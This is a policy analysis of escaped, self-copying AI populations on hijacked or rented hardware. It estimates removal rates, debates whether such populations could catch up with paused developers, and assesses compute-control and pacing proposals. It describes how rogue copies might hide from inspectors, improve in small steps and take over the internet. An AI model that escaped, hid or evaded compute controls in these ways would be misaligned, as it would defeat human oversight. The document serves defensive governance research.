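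The removal rate for copies on rented or hijacked hardware is unknown, and there is no good evidence that it is rising. A rough calculation, which assumes that each copy on a hijacked machine has the same chance of removal every day, shows how uncertain the rate is. If the median copy lasted 10 days, the time a company takes to detect an intrusion, defenders would remove about 7 percent of copies a day. If it lasted 83 days, the time that passed before Services Australia heard from OpenAI, they would remove about 0.8 percent a day.

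In the earlier example, identity checks reduced the rate of new copies to 5 percent a day. The population would then shrink by 2 percent a day if 7 percent of copies were removed daily, but double about every two and a half weeks if only 0.8 percent were. It is therefore unclear from the available figures whether the checks would stop the population from growing or only slow its growth.

The higher figure is probably too optimistic for a population that is trying to hide. The 10-day median covers only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, and detecting an intrusion does not remove every copy it left behind. The median is also weak evidence about copies on rented servers, where there may be no break-in to detect. The lower figure might well be too pessimistic, because it comes from a single case in which the agent did not stay, and a persistent copy would leave more traces.

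The trend is also unclear. Defenders have better tools than a year ago, but AI has become much better at hacking and may be getting better at hiding. If both sides improve at the same pace, the removal rate won't change.

Researchers could partly measure how well defenders find and remove rogue AI without waiting for one to escape. Guan and colleagues could repeat their worm test with a security team on duty and a worm that tried to avoid detection, then count how many copies the team removed each day. A cloud provider could let testers rent servers under false names to run a harmless self-copying program, then time how long its staff took to find all the servers. Repeating either trial every few months, with newer models on both sides, would show whether the removal rate was rising or falling.

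## Whether rogue AI would overtake developers who slow down

Ngo argues that rogue AI would fall behind because developers would keep improving their own models. If developers stopped, perhaps after finding signs of serious misalignment, a rogue population with very little compute might eventually catch up. Ryan Greenblatt raised this possibility in the 2024 exchange, and it was the main reason he found self-copying AI scary.

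### Greenblatt's worry and Ngo's answer

Greenblatt thought that people would want to slow down if misalignment looked like a huge risk, and that serious rogue AIs were more likely to exist in that situation. A slowdown would then have to restrain rogue AIs as well as companies, and the AIs might be harder to restrain. Companies have human employees, which makes them easier to track and shut down. AI projects are also usually short of skilled labour, but rogue AIs that were good at machine learning could supply their own.

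Ngo answered that rogue AIs could not keep up with the developers unless the AIs were very good at surviving or at improving themselves, or there was a big slowdown. If people could coordinate on a slowdown that big, he expected they could also coordinate on "massively throttling" rogue AIs. He made a similar point to Segerie by extending his comparison with North Korea. If the United States and China had enough political will to stop racing each other, he said, China could also pressure North Korea to stop.

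Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk but thought some would remain, because fully cutting off rogue AIs might be considerably harder than a big slowdown. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that quite powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown effort 20 percent less likely to work. He did not say whether he meant a fifth of the original chance or 20 percentage points. If the effort would otherwise succeed half the time, its chance of success would fall substantially, to 40 percent on the first reading or 30 percent on the second.

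Greenblatt also thought rogue AIs would have more skilled labour than any human organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. Greenblatt noted that developers would have vast amounts of AI labour too, some of it possibly misaligned, and he did not know which side would end up with the advantage. He suspected that a full defence might require things organisations would refuse to do, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents that might break the law to take resources before rogue AIs could.

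### Policing training and policing copies

Ngo was discussing throttling rogue AIs' access to compute, while Greenblatt was discussing cutting it off completely, which is much harder. But even throttling requires inspectors to look for much smaller amounts of compute than enforcing a pause does.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes it easy for countries to see each other's projects, though this could change. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulatory proposals often cite a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second as a threshold. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so such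 a cluster would have about 100,000 of them. The table shows how many sites of each size the world's 16 million H100-equivalents could have filled at the end of 2025.

| What inspectors would look for | H100s per site | Largest possible number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster at the 10^20 threshold | 100,000 | 160 |
| A copy of Wijk's 10-trillion-parameter model | 160 | 100,000 |
| A copy of a small open-weight model | 1 | 16 million |

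Inspectors looking for rogue copies can miss many more sites than inspectors enforcing a pause, though, and still succeed. One hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could defeat a pause, while a rogue population spread across a hundred hidden groups of 100 chips might be too weak to matter. A pause would also directly obstruct a rogue population that was trying to overtake the developers. If the population needed 10,000 linked chips for a month to train a better model, the inspectors checking for cheating companies could detect it too. To avoid them, it would have to improve in smaller steps, for example by adjusting existing models or writing better software for them to use.

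This advantage would fade as training became more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to become outdated soon, so they propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes a month on 10,000 H100s today would take a month on 100 H100s in a little over four years. Inspectors enforcing the pause would then have to find groups of chips as small as one cell of a rogue population. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a pause, because the paused companies do much of the research. Barnett and Scher list which compute to monitor after a halt as an open question.

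### Which pause measures reach small users

The "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would halt training above a threshold by controlling hardware, tracking chips and regulating their supply. Only some of these measures would affect a rogue AI population running on a few dozen chips at a time.

| Measure | Likely effect on small groups of chips |
|---|---|
| Caps on the number of operations | Very little, because small groups stay below the cap |
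| Fixed sets, which limit the chips that can work together | Would obstruct a very large model but not one that fits on a single chip |
| Offline licensing, under which chips need a valid licence to keep working | Would disable any unlicensed chip, but not a hijacked one whose owner has a licence |
| Model locking, which restricts where a model can run | Might stop a stolen model from running elsewhere, but not an open-weight model |
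| Chip registry and chain of custody | Would expose missing chips if the registry included small purchases |
| Know-your-customer checks | Would stop poorly disguised buyers if the checks covered small orders |
| Export and production controls | Would make chips scarcer for everyone |

Offline licensing looks the most useful against rogue AI, since it works as well on one smuggled chip as on 100,000. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some measures that require hardware changes are not ready, and chips already in use would presumably lack those changes. If governments also limited production, older chips would remain a large share of the world's supply for longer.

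Ngo is therefore probably right that a world able to pause AI could also throttle rogue AI, but it would have to decide to do so. Governments could enforce a pause for the first few years by watching a couple of hundred sites. To throttle rogue AI, they would have to extend the registry, licences and identity checks to small users, whom Sastry, Heim and colleagues wanted to exempt to protect their privacy. They would also need many more countries to cooperate.

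### The pacing proposals of 2026

Since the summer of 2026, much of the debate has been about "pacing", which usually means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, pointed out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) described their language as careful and slightly vague. Their request did not cover AI that had already escaped.

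Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He feared that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm, something closer to a rogue population, could take over the internet. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that people will want to slow down when AI is already misbehaving. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. These might prevent such a swarm from forming, but they would not remove one that already existed.

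In November, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains that the government could block a model's training as well as its release. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

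Parts of the outline would help indirectly. Government agencies or outside organisations they license would test models for loss of control, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents, which could give governments earlier warning of an escape. Better protection of model weights would make escapes and thefts less likely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to work on weight security and alignment. Amodei also wants compute controls, but aimed at China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three bills that Amodei supports.

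Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A rogue AI population would not be party to the agreement and could try to exceed any limit the companies respected.

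None of the three proposals is a plan for finding and switching off AI on rented or hijacked hardware. They are also still vague about the slowdown itself. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the disclosures, and then move compute away from making models more capable. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The audits would not cover rogue AIs, but the extra supply of AI services might make it harder for them to earn money.

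### How long catching up would take

Suppose developers stop completely. Let G be the distance between the rogue population's models and the paused frontier, measured in years of normal progress, and let s be the population's compute as a share of a leading developer's. Assume that the population improves its models at s^α times the developer's normal speed, where α is a measure of how much research depends on compute. It then catches up after

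t = G / s^α years.

A hundredfold cut in compute makes progress a hundred times slower if α is 1, ten times slower if α is 0.5, and about four times slower if α is 0.3. Nobody knows the value of α for a population of AIs doing research in hiding.

If the population's compute grows by a factor g each year, its research speeds up as well, and the time becomes

t = ln(1 + G α ln g / s^α) / (α ln g) years.

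The table assumes that the population starts with an open-weight model half a year behind the frontier, so G is 0.5. It compares the population's compute with OpenAI's, which was 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the columns with growth, the population's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's total compute.

| α | 10,000 H100s, no growth | 10,000 H100s, with growth | 1,000 H100s, no growth | 1,000 H100s, with growth |
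|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 years | 4.6 years | 870 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 6.6 years | 3.0 years | 21 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.3 | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 3.0 years |

Access controls could make a large difference by stopping the rogue population's compute from growing. With α at 0.5, this raises the time it needs to catch up from 3.0 years to 6.6, and also cutting its compute tenfold raises it to 21. The growth columns are probably too pessimistic when α is high, because catching up in 4.6 years with α at 1 would require more than 800,000 H100-equivalents by the end, which would be very hard to hide.

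The most important assumption is that the rogue AI population has to do its own research. If open-weight developers stayed outside the pause and continued at half the normal speed, the population could download a model as good as the paused frontier after a year, however few chips it had. If it stole a frontier model's weights, it would catch up at once. A pause that left out open-weight developers or neglected weight security could therefore fail even if chip sellers turned away every suspicious customer.

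Open-weight developers might stall too, because many of them depend on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the US frontier but cannot make them equal or superior. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that a slower US frontier would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A rogue population would face the same limits. If open-weight models stopped improving three months short of the frontier, a population with 10,000 H100s and no growth would still need 3.3 years to make the remaining three months of progress, with α at 0.5.

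Developers who only slow down are much harder to catch. If they continue at a fraction p of their normal speed, the population gains on them only if s^α is greater than p. Larsen and Dean consider a 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research. A developer that cut its share from 64 percent to 15 percent would keep 23, 48 or 65 percent of its normal speed with α at 1, 0.5 or 0.3. The population with 10,000 H100s would move at 0.6, 7.6 or 21 percent of the developer's normal speed, so it would fall further behind in every case.

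Even if the five developers paused completely, catching up with them would not be enough for a takeover. They would still have about 600 times as much compute as the rogue AI population, and they could use it to run equally good models for defence. With α at 0.5, the population would need about 20 years to get a year ahead of the paused frontier if its compute did not grow, or about five years if it did.

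The danger therefore depends on how long and how complete the slowdown is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. A rogue population doing its own research would probably not catch up in that time. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades. A rogue population could catch up within ten years in most of the cases in the table, so people who favor the longest halts have the most reason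 to want controls that cover small users.
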